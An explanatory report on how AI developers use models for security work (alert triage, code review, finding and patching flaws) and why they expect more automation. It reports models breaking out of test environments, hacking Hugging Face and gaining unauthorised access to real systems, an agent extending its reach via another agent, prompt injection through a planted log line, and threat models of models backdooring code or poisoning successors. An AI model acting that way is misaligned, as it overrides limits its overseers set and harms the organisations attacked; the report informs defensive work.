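# Using AI models to secure the companies that build them, and how safeguards must grow with capability

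## What does an AI developer have to protect, and what does its security team do?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, give those models a growing share of their security work. This work protects a company's systems, data and models against theft, alteration and misuse. A model that does this work is a defending model. It may read warnings from monitoring software, investigate a suspected break-in, check new code for flaws, or repair the flaws it finds. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of this, and the tasks, the vocabulary and many of the rules date from that time.

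### What there is to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to a report by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. The stolen copy also lacks the filters and monitors that the developer had put around the original, and nobody can take it back. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently.

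Research know-how is smaller and leaks more easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its value by reporting that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Such a method can leak through one conversation or one visible screen, even if the servers are locked down.

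An attacker may also prefer to change a model rather than copy it. Someone who can alter the training data or training code could give a future model a hidden behavior, and the developer would then release that model to its customers. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also assesses dangers from the company's own models, including a model that poisons the training data of its successors and one that plants backdoors (hidden ways in) in the company's code.

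Customers also send developers contracts, source code and private questions, which the developers have to keep confidential. A few customers, however, misuse the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. In one case, criminals stole API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped much, because the customer was also a victim.

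### The work, from design to red-teaming

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on the measures it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The team planned against six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins and coercion, cloud servers, expanding limited access into full access, and taking data out of the company.

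Much of the defence against these lies in design, where the main rule is least privilege, which means that each person and program gets only the access the task requires. A payroll clerk can open salary records but not model weights. This limits the blast radius, the most damage that an account or an AI system could do with the access it has. Someone who steals the clerk's password learns what everybody earns but gets no further.

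Developers add two-person approval for their most sensitive systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, recommended it for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needed to get in would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive access for a limited time. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this procedure for model weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for a second person's consent, and the access later expires automatically. A thief who stole one account would still need the second person's consent. The 2023 rule was about people, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports cuts to the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access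 to weights or customer data.

Another design measure relies on the size of the weights, which run to terabytes. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take more than two days, which gives someone a chance to notice. The limit doesn't protect a research idea that an employee remembers and takes elsewhere.

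The next step is code review, in which another engineer reads a change to a program before it takes effect and looks for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should prevent. The US standards agency NIST counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software, so an expenses system that lets managers approve their own claims has a vulnerability even if its code runs exactly as written. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as design and as late as deployment, so reading code will not catch them all.

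The team therefore also searches systems already in use, hoping to find vulnerabilities before anyone has an exploit, which is a working way of using one. A vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day. Once they learn of it, they write a patch, but the patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that exploits can appear within hours of a patch, and advises companies to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

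Monitoring software watches the running systems and raises alerts. Alert triage means deciding which alerts point to a real attack and which the team can close. Suppose an employee's account signs in from Lisbon at three in the morning. If the employee is on holiday there, the alert is a false positive, which is a harmless event flagged as an attack. If a thief has the password and the analyst closes the alert because they assume the employee is on holiday, the team misses an attack. With the same information, a team can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and many false positives in a row make people careless.

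AI developers have also failed to act on correct warnings about their own models and training. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so models kept training in them for longer than they should have. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Weeks later, the models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

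When an alert turns out to be a real intrusion, investigators take over. They use logs to determine what the intruder reached, and they work out how the intrusion began. They also cut off the intruder's access, for instance by disabling an account or taking a service offline.

Insiders are harder to catch because they have authorized access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from spring 2026 in which a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Anthropic contained the incident quickly,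 within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

Red-teaming means attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Anthropic uses penetration testers, who simulate break-ins, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical example shows how these tasks fit together. A developer has an internal web page where researchers look up the results of training runs. The page checks that visitors are employees but not that they belong to the project, so a payroll clerk can read the results for the company's most secret model.

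A red-teamer with an ordinary staff account comes across this and files a report. A second engineer repeats the steps on a test copy filled with dummy data and finds where in the code the missing check belongs. If the steps had failed, the team would have closed the report as a false positive. The two then rate the danger as high because, although an outsider cannot reach the page directly, one stolen staff password would be enough. They take the most sensitive results offline that afternoon.

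An investigator now searches the logs for earlier visits by people outside the project. There are three, all by researchers who had followed an old link. If one of them had downloaded everything at midnight, the flaw would have become an incident.

The page's owner writes a patch that adds the check. The reviewer asks whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. It does, because the "download" button on the same page uses separate code that also lacks the check. The second version of the patch covers both. On the test copy, the original steps now fail, and researchers on the project can still see their own results. The team deploys the patch, repeats the test on the live system, and finds one server still running the old version. Before closing the report, they update that server, test again, and add an automatic test that will fail if anybody removes the check.

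Anthropic points out that when a report comes with a working demonstration of the flaw, a model can test a patch against it. This makes checking the patch much faster, but it would not have revealed the problem with the download button, because the demonstration covered only the page.

### Three purposes of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model, or harm to it, less likely or less severe. A developer has three different things to prevent: people misusing the model, people stealing it or tampering with it, and the model doing harm itself. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap covers these under "safeguards" (a narrower use of the word than the one here), "security" and "alignment", respectively.

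A company can do one of these jobs well and still fail at the others. The typical protection against misuse is a classifier, a smaller model that checks what another model reads, writes or does, and can block it. A classifier might stop an answer that has begun to explain how to make a biological weapon. It will sometimes also stop a harmless answer to a biology student, which is a false positive. But a thief who has the weights can run the model without the classifier. Two-person approval makes that theft harder but doesn't stop a paying customer from asking for malicious software. Neither measure deals with a model that takes a misaligned action, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that nobody asked for. The models in the Hugging Face case were in OpenAI's own tests, and the company blamed them for the hacking (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

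The tools for stopping criminals and for controlling a company's own models overlap. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake, and the models were running without their usual cyber classifiers so that the tests could measure their full ability. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The missing classifiers were built to stop criminals, but they might well have stopped the models too. Anthropic has since added a classifier for test environments that looks for attempts to escape, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

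A defending model needs all three kinds of protection at once. Suppose a developer hands alert triage to an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps. It reads the alert about Lisbon, searches the logs, looks at the employee's calendar, and then closes the alert or locks the account. This agent is a tool, and an employee or someone with a stolen key could use its knowledge of break-ins to commit them. It is also a target, because an attacker who copies it can study what it overlooks, and one who tampers with it can make it let an attack through. An attacker can also mislead it without touching its weights, through prompt injection, which means planting text where the model will read it in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. For example, a line in a login record might state that the security team has already approved the visit. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's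 deputy security chief, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that the success rate of such attacks keeps falling but is not zero.

The agent is also an insider, with permission to read logs and lock accounts. Clinton argues that an agent that drifts from its owner's intent looks just like an insider attack. Organisations in a survey Clinton cites took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, but an agent can do its damage in minutes.

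Clinton's own example is milder. Anthropic had an agent that helped with incidents. It could post in the company's chat, draft documents, and read production logs, which held no personal data. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the cause, noticed that the responsible person had not arrived, and asked another agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked, and they did, because the agent's access let it do little damage. But nobody had planned for it to ask another agent for help, which extended what it could effectively do without any new permissions.

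## What security work do models already do inside AI companies?

The incident agent that requested a fix from another agent is one of several models that do security work at Anthropic. Others sort alerts, check designs before anyone writes code, and review nearly every change to the company's software. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have published accounts of similar work.

Almost everything known about these systems comes from the companies that run them, and several of the accounts also advertise a product. None of the companies reports a control group, such as a randomly chosen half of its alerts handled by analysts without a model. They mostly compare current results with past ones. But over the same period the models improved, engineers produced far more code, and the security teams changed their procedures, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the defending model.

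### Sorting alerts

Anthropic (2026) gives the most detailed account of alert triage, describing a system called CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence). Jackie Bow's detection team at the company had a first version running within a day, and wrote it largely by talking to Claude. CLUE supplies the context that alerts lack. The warning about the sign-in from Lisbon, for instance, would not show that the employee was on holiday, which might appear only in a chat message. To find such facts, analysts used to switch between five or six tools, each with its own query language.

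CLUE works on each alert before an analyst sees it. Claude first enriches the alert by searching the company's chat, internal documents, code and databases for anything relevant. It might find that a team had announced maintenance for that night, or that the account often signs in at odd hours. It then gives the alert one of four labels (false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behavior) and a confidence score, which analysts use to decide where to look first.

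Analysts can also ask CLUE questions in plain English, such as which logins to a system failed over the past day. One instance of Claude, the orchestrator, sends out sub-agents to run database queries in parallel, then combines their findings into a summary. An investigation takes three or four minutes and averages nearly 11 queries and 25 tool calls (uses of another program, such as a search). In one demonstration, the team asked whether, in the previous two months, three contractors had opened documents they shouldn't have. CLUE took minutes and listed every query it had run. Bow estimates that the same work would have taken at least half a day by hand.

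Bow's team decides which tools and data Claude may use but, unlike older security software, does not prescribe a fixed sequence of steps. CLUE may therefore investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic considers this an advantage because a second approach sometimes finds what the first missed, but it also means that an alert's label can depend on luck. The team is experimenting with running several investigations of one alert in parallel, which would at least show when they disagree.

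In 30 days, CLUE ran about 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken people 1,870 hours, or nearly twelve full-time analysts working for the month. If the averages above hold for that month, CLUE completed about 1,100 investigations, each equivalent to 1.7 hours of human work. Anthropic did not save 1,870 hours, because it says no analyst could reasonably run that many queries by hand. Without CLUE, people would have investigated less thoroughly or not at all. Analysts used to lack the time to examine low-confidence alerts, and CLUE now examines every one. This wider coverage may well be more valuable than the time saved.

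False positives fell from roughly one in three alerts to 7%. Anthropic seems to mean alerts that reach an analyst, though it doesn't explain how it counted. Part of the drop could come from a change in labeling. If analysts used to count a warning about planned maintenance as a false positive, and CLUE labels it expected behavior, the rate would fall even if detection didn't improve. The team concedes that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. It reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how to measure the rate at which Claude catches things analysts would have missed and misses things they would have caught.

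OpenAI has gone at least as far in handing over this work. Its co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that models triage almost all initial security alerts before people get involved. The company increasingly connects these alerts to automatic responses within set limits, while people still make the highest-impact decisions. Brockman gives no error rates. His advice to other companies seems more cautious than OpenAI's own practice. He recommends starting the agent on alerts that people have already resolved, and letting it close narrowly defined false positives on its own only as the last step.

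Google's figures are larger and harder to interpret. According to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), agents in its security operations centre triage tens of thousands of written threat reports a month and have cut the time needed to deal with a threat by more than 90%. Sorting alerts from a monitoring system is a different task. deSouza (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reports that a triage agent handled over 5 million alerts between January and April 2026 and did in one minute what takes a person thirty. Google sells this agent, and deSouza does not separate Google's own alerts from its customers'.

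Microsoft's published triage figures come entirely from work for customers. Its Defender Experts analysts monitor other companies' systems. *Charting the Future of SOC* (Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar, 2025) reports that agents work on 75% of the phishing and malware incidents that reach these analysts. People and agents together resolve incidents nearly 72% faster than before.

### Why few false positives can hide missed attacks

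Most of these figures measure speed or false positives. Security teams care at least as much about missed attacks, and a low false-positive rate is not evidence that few attacks are missed.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks. A program that closes every alert gets 9,990 of them right, so it is 99.9% accurate. It produces no false positives, but it is useless because it misses every attack. The table compares it with two other imaginary systems that sort the same alerts.

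| What the system does | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False positives sent to analysts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.90% |
| Sends on one alert, an obvious attack | 1 | 9 | 0 | 99.91% |
| Sends on 100 alerts | 9 | 1 | 91 | 99.08% |

A sensible security team would choose the system that forwards 100 alerts, even though it has the lowest accuracy and by far the most false positives. Analysts can review the 91 harmless alerts in a few days, whereas recovering from eight more break-ins could take months.

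Real attacks are rare, so harmless alerts dominate any overall score. For example, deSouza says that another Google product, which searches millions of events a day for threats to a customer, has "98% accuracy". If Google means the share of events that the product classifies correctly, and fewer than 2% of events are real threats, a program that ignored every event would score higher. CLUE's 7% also doesn't show how many attacks it misses. If 100 alerts reach Anthropic's analysts and 93 are genuine, the alerts that CLUE had already labelled harmless might contain several attacks or none.

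To find out how many real attacks a model has missed, a company has to recheck the alerts it closed, which is laborious. If a model sends on one obvious attack and closes 9,999 other alerts, nine of them real attacks, an analyst who rechecks 100 of the closed alerts at random has only about a 9% chance of finding any of the nine. The company can instead stage attacks and count how many the model flags, but this covers only the kinds of attack that its testers think of.

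Microsoft's method comes closer to what is needed. Liu and colleagues first run a new agent on old cases and measure its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real attacks) and recall (the share of real attacks that it flags). The agent then investigates new cases alongside human analysts, so the two can be compared directly on the same cases. Microsoft has not published the results of either step. Recall on old cases is also likely to be too high, because any attack that everyone missed at the time was recorded as harmless.

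### Reviewing designs and code

Triage deals with attacks that may already be under way, but models also look for weaknesses before software goes into use. At Anthropic, this work has grown with the amount of code. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code the company merges into its shared codebase. Engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Once most of them were running several agents at a time, human review limited how fast the company could move.

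The checks begin with a project's design document. One of the security team's first automated tools was a web application in which Claude compares this document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The application lists likely vulnerabilities and suggests remedies. Anthropic later connected it to an index of company policies, past decisions and related systems, so that it can also identify what the document leaves out. According to Clinton, the tool saved most of the application security team's time. Project teams may now approve their own launch if Claude rates the risk as low enough. Betz and Shah (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describe a comparable process at Google, in which agents check each planned launch against more than 200 security requirements and pass the high-risk cases to engineers.

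Clinton thinks design review matters less than it used to. It began when a design mistake could mean months of redevelopment, but engineers can now build several prototypes of a major feature within hours. Much of the checking therefore now happens while the code is being written. Anthropic keeps its rules for secure code in instruction files that Claude reads as it works. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, the team updates the relevant file so that Claude avoids it in future. Claude also reviews its own code for common vulnerabilities during the same session.

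When the code is ready to merge, several other agents review it. Each has a narrow task and can look up past incidents. Clinton prefers this to a single all-purpose reviewer because one agent may catch what another gets wrong, and because the agents do not share biases and blind spots. The claim about blind spots is probably too strong, since agents that run on the same model will still tend to overlook some of the same things, even though separate instructions and material make them differ.

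The agents have to write a proof that each finding is valid. Clinton reports that this gave the company confidence in the agents' findings, and that the share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The numbers first appeared in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced a commercial version, and they cover all kinds of bugs, not only security flaws. A busy colleague who skims a change and approves it leaves no comment, so a rise was almost certain once agents read everything closely. More comments could also mean that the code got worse, and there is no comparison group to distinguish between these explanations.

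According to the same announcement, engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though that figure excludes any bad findings they ignored. Of the changes with more than 1,000 lines, 84% had at least one finding, and the average was 7.5. Of the changes under 50 lines, 31% had at least one. A single-line change to a live service, of the sort that people usually approve at a glance, would have broken authentication, the check on who is signing in. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem on their own.

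A review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25 on average. At those prices, a company that merges 1,000 changes a day would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a day. Clinton expects Anthropic's total bill to rise with the amount of code, even as each review gets cheaper.

In its March announcement, Anthropic stressed that the system would not approve changes and that approval was "still a human call". Clinton describes a looser arrangement in which Claude reviews and merges changes to some code and people later check a sample of its approvals, while entire codebases still require a person's approval.

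Clinton also reports that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This is the most useful number in any of the companies' accounts because it is the only one that shows how much the checks would miss, about two thirds in this case. All of these bugs had slipped past the checks in place at the time, so they were presumably harder to spot than average, and catching a third of them is a real gain. But the estimate may be too high, because the review agents can look up past incidents and Clinton doesn't explain whether Anthropic removed that information before testing them on the same incidents.

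After release, Claude helps investigate faults, as the incident agent did. It also carries out migrations, in which a company rewrites many programs at once to remove a weakness they all share. For a migration, a security chief used to need some of every department's engineering time over several quarters, but Claude can now change tens of thousands of lines of code within days.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

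Old code needs attention too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) argues that finding vulnerabilities used to be the bottleneck, and that defenders now find more than they can patch. Finding a flaw improves security only once someone has confirmed it, found the responsible team and installed a working fix.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, the company's attempt to automate that whole sequence. The Defense Factory grew out of an emergency effort in 2026 that took precedence over everything except critical business operations. More than 250 people worked on the effort, which covered over 100 service areas.

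The Factory runs as a loop. Agents first combine cloud records, deployment settings and staff data into an inventory of what the company runs, which parts outsiders can reach, and who is responsible for each. In the discovery stage, agents scan the code, trace possible routes of attack, and add their findings to the reports from other tools. In the validation stage, an agent starts a copy of the affected service in an isolated environment and tries to trigger the suspected flaw. Concluding from the code that an attack should work is not enough. The system discards the environment after each run so that leftovers from one test can't distort the next.

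Agents then assign each confirmed flaw to an owner and prepare a patch. They test whether the patch removes the flaw and whether the service still behaves normally. A person reviews consequential changes before they take effect, and afterwards someone has to check that the patch works on the live system. At each stage, the agents read and add to a shared file of notes about the system, so they don't have to start over in the next round.

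OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The inventory was still incomplete, and teams were working on urgent problems while the loop was still being built. The 250 people who were allowed to drop their other work may therefore have contributed as much to that number as the models did.

The agents sorted the findings badly at first. Their severity labels were too broad and varied with the wording of their instructions. OpenAI wrote down how its reviewers would have ranked sample cases, and why, and tested the agents against these judgments. It also stopped sending findings to engineers until the agents had become better at recognising duplicates, which made up 37% of the total. Teams eventually accepted 90.6% of the ownership assignments, which matters because a flaw that no team owns tends to stay open.

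Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings in a running system, and after this step the false-positive rate was 0.81%. That rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the findings that the agents did not reproduce. Suppose that 1,000 findings come in and 370 are duplicates. If the 19.5% refers to the remaining 630, the agents reproduced about 123, of which perhaps one was a false positive, and about 507 were left over. Many of those are presumably harmless, but some could be real, because the test environment may have lacked a component that the service needs, a problem that OpenAI ran into repeatedly. *Mantis*, a set of open-source instructions for security agents, warns that a finding may be real even if agents fail to reproduce it, and that attackers may not be able to use a reproduced flaw in every setting.

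OpenAI had to roll back 0.53% of the fixes. This low rate suggests that few fixes had side effects, since engineers usually withdraw a patch when it breaks something. It doesn't show that the fixes were complete, because a patch that only partly closes a hole breaks nothing and stays in place. Follow-up checks also found that some patches had entered the codebase but had not reached all of the company's machines. OpenAI then expanded its checks on deployed fixes, but it did not let the system reopen cases automatically because it was still working out how to allow for ordinary deployment delays.

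The company has promised a technical post, in which it will need to give the denominator for each percentage. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other organisations, recommends tracking human effort and cost, but OpenAI has not published either figure for its own Factory.

Google's experience helps explain why all of these systems put so much work into validation. Betz and Shah report that when teams simply pointed a model at their code, fewer than 7% of its findings were real. Google's internal version of Mantis first summarises each file, then each folder, then the whole codebase, which cuts the text that the models have to process by over 85%. A "strategist" agent uses the summaries to pick out risky areas, and research agents read the code there. Other agents remove duplicates and challenge the remaining findings. The system then tries to demonstrate each flaw in an isolated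 environment before it alerts a developer. For repairs, another group of agents reproduces the failure, traces its cause, writes a patch and reruns the tests, and a person reviews the patches that pass. Betz and Shah give no true-positive rate for this internal version.

In *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*, lalitm, a maintainer of Perfetto's trace processor (a program that reads performance recordings), describes reports that a central team at Google began sending the project in spring 2026. The reports came from an AI scanner, which may or may not be Mantis. Of 21 reports, 17 (81%) described real problems. The other 4 led to no action, because the danger was purely hypothetical or the fix would have required a redesign out of proportion to the risk. This is a small sample from one project, and lalitm suspects that a person removes the obvious mistakes before the reports go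 out, so the scanner's own rate could be lower. Even so, this is better evidence than most of the companies' figures, because the person who judged the reports had not built the scanner.

Microsoft uses agents to look for weaknesses that code scanning cannot find, where each part of a cloud service follows the rules but the combination is unsafe. For example, one service may trust another too readily, an access token may permit slightly more than it should, and a network setting may expose an internal interface to neighbouring systems. An attacker who found all three could get in. The agents build a profile of each service and a tree of the protections it should have, which can contain thousands of items. They then check the code, settings and live systems for evidence of each protection, and consider how the gaps might combine. The company reports that its engineers confirmed more than 90%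 of the findings, and that a review that used to take weeks now takes hours. A missing second layer of defence counts as a finding even if no attack is known, so the confirmed findings include less urgent problems than flaws that an agent has reproduced.

The same methods are useful after someone steals a company's source code, because the company has to find the flaws in it before the thief does. In one such investigation, AI agents at Google's Mandiant unit found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*.

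Repairs are harder to judge than findings. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* sets out a reasonable standard for the company's commercial tool. Where possible, the agent adds a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. Otherwise, it records what remains unproven. An engineer then decides whether to apply the patch. At scale, though, people confirm only a minority of the repairs. Among the tool's customers, reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed by June 2026, while the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

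The Perfetto reports show when such a test is enough. Most of the 17 flaws were mechanical. In ten of them, the program did not check whether data would fit into the space reserved for it. A coding agent could fix such a flaw in about ten minutes by changing 10 or 20 lines, which the maintainer then read closely. In another flaw, one part of the program could keep referring to another that no longer existed. A small patch would have stopped the immediate error and passed the test, but the maintainer considered it a "horrible hack" and instead reorganised that part of the program, a job that had been waiting for almost a year.

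## Why do developers expect models to do most of this work soon?

Anthropic and OpenAI expect models to do most routine security work within months, while people supervise them and still make the most consequential decisions. This summary combines several forecasts and targets, each covering part of the work. Neither company seems to have said what percentage of all security work models will do by a given date.

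### The forecasts and their dates

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, made one of the earliest forecasts. He expected AI-powered "virtual employees" to start working on corporate networks within a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (22 April 2025). Security agents at the time typically had one narrow job, such as responding to phishing alerts, while a virtual employee would have its own memory and its own role in the company. OpenAI took a more modest public position in its March 2025 post *Security on the path to AGI*, which described AI agents as an addition to ordinary threat detection and incident response.

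The statements from 2026 go further. In April, Anthropic advised companies to have a model investigate every alert before a person sees it. It also judged that models could already run detection work from end to end, by reading reports about new attacks, writing rules to detect them, searching for matches and adjusting rules that raise too many alerts. In July, Clinton wrote that a model with enough context about the company's code and live systems can take over most of incident response. Clinton also advised security chiefs to plan for the models they will have in six months.

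OpenAI's strongest statement came that summer from Brockman, who wrote that every organisation would need to begin "significantly automating its security program" over the coming months to stay secure. He was forecasting what companies would need to do, partly because attackers are getting faster, but not how much they would manage to automate.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets two relevant goals with a deadline of 1 January 2027. One is "fully automated attack investigations", with "minimal or no human involvement". These investigations concern people who use Claude to attack others, for example for espionage. The system would look for patterns across many users, and at first it would cover only some of Anthropic's products and only possible cyber attacks. Anthropic could therefore meet the goal while its staff still investigated every break-in at the company itself.

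The other goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", does concern the company's own systems. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. Both goals were still open on 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the deadline.

By then Anthropic had met a third goal early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the outsiders who attacked its biological weapons classifiers for bug bounties between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

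The companies have similar expectations for research. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). A company that expects this of research would likely also expect its security engineers' work to change.

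Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. Clinton reported in July 2026 that agents with their own accounts, working on tasks for several days, already operate at Anthropic and elsewhere, so the 2025 forecast seems to have come true at least there. Futurism's *Tall Tales* is skeptical of such forecasts, citing a series of security failures involving agents and the companies' financial interest in bold predictions. It also recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months. That didn't happen, but in 2026 Clinton put Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic at about 80%. Amodei got the date wrong but was much closer on the direction, and the January deadlines deserve the same caution.

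### Four meanings of "most"

Whether models do "most" of the security work depends on whether one counts tasks, hours, findings or decisions. The table shows one month at an imaginary company.

| What the company counts | Total | Done by models | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: alerts investigated | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Hours spent investigating those alerts | 1,495 | 495 | 33% |
| Findings: confirmed flaws | 300 | 240 | 80% |
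| Decisions to shut down a service, notify customers or accept a known risk | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The model spends three minutes on each of its alerts, while the analysts spend ten hours on each of the 100 hardest. The model's share of the total hours is 33% if we count its own time. If people would have needed half an hour for each alert it investigated, the model did the equivalent of 4,950 hours of human work, and its share rises to 83%.

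Real companies show the same split. At OpenAI, models already triage almost all initial alerts. The clearest figure for hours comes from its research organisation, where OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, so agents put in about 76% of the working time. But people still set the research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

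Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in its April 2026 release that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find, more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average for fixes, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. If Mozilla also made its usual number of fixes that month, the model helped find about 95% of the flaws fixed, though people still decided what to patch.

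Models have made less progress in making decisions. Clinton reports that Intercom, a software company, lets its system approve 19% of code changes automatically. That is far below half, and few companies publish any figure for how much authority they delegate. The figure also covers only code approvals, and approving code commits a company to less than telling its customers about a break-in does.

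No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how much of its total security work models do. The closest is OpenAI's statement that models handle "almost all" initial alerts, which covers one task and gives no number. To measure the overall share, a company would have to record the work people do without a model as carefully as it logs its agents. It would also have to decide how many closed alerts equal one investigation of a stolen password.

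### More code than people can review

One argument for the expectation starts from volume. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to, and human review could not keep up. Clinton refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that describes how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *r* of the time stays as it was and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

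overall speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *s*).

Suppose a change to a program takes ten days from idea to release, two of them for review. If the other eight days of work become eight times faster, they take one day, and the whole cycle takes three. The company is then about 3.3 times faster, and review has grown from 20% of the cycle to two thirds. Even if everything else took no time, review would still take two days, so the company could never become more than five times faster without speeding up review.

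OpenAI describes the same effect in its research. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort and to limit further progress.

Amdahl's law covers the time one change takes, but when there are many changes, a queue also forms. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and engineers submit 800, then 700 are waiting after the first week and 1,400 after the second. The company can hire eight times as many reviewers, slow its engineers down, have people review only some of the code, or give the work to models. Anthropic has chosen a mixture of the last two.

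Companies also have a queue of vulnerability reports, and in April 2026 Anthropic told them to plan for about ten times as many over the following two years or so. Defenders already find more flaws than they can patch, so the expected increase pushes companies to automate the steps after discovery too. In the Defense Factory, OpenAI expects teams to "progressively automate more of the process" between discovery and repair.

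People could not read this much code without models, but that doesn't show that models review it well enough. The volume is also partly the companies' choice, since their models write most of the code that now needs review, and a developer worried about its reviews could ship less. Engineers are writing eight times as much code, but some security work, such as detecting contractors who misuse their access, grows much more slowly.

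### Longer tasks, uneven results

The other main argument is that models are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

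If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, models would manage tasks of around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Many security investigations and repairs are shorter than that.

Models are improving at security work at a similar, if somewhat slower, rate. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. That is almost a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than a threefold increase per year.

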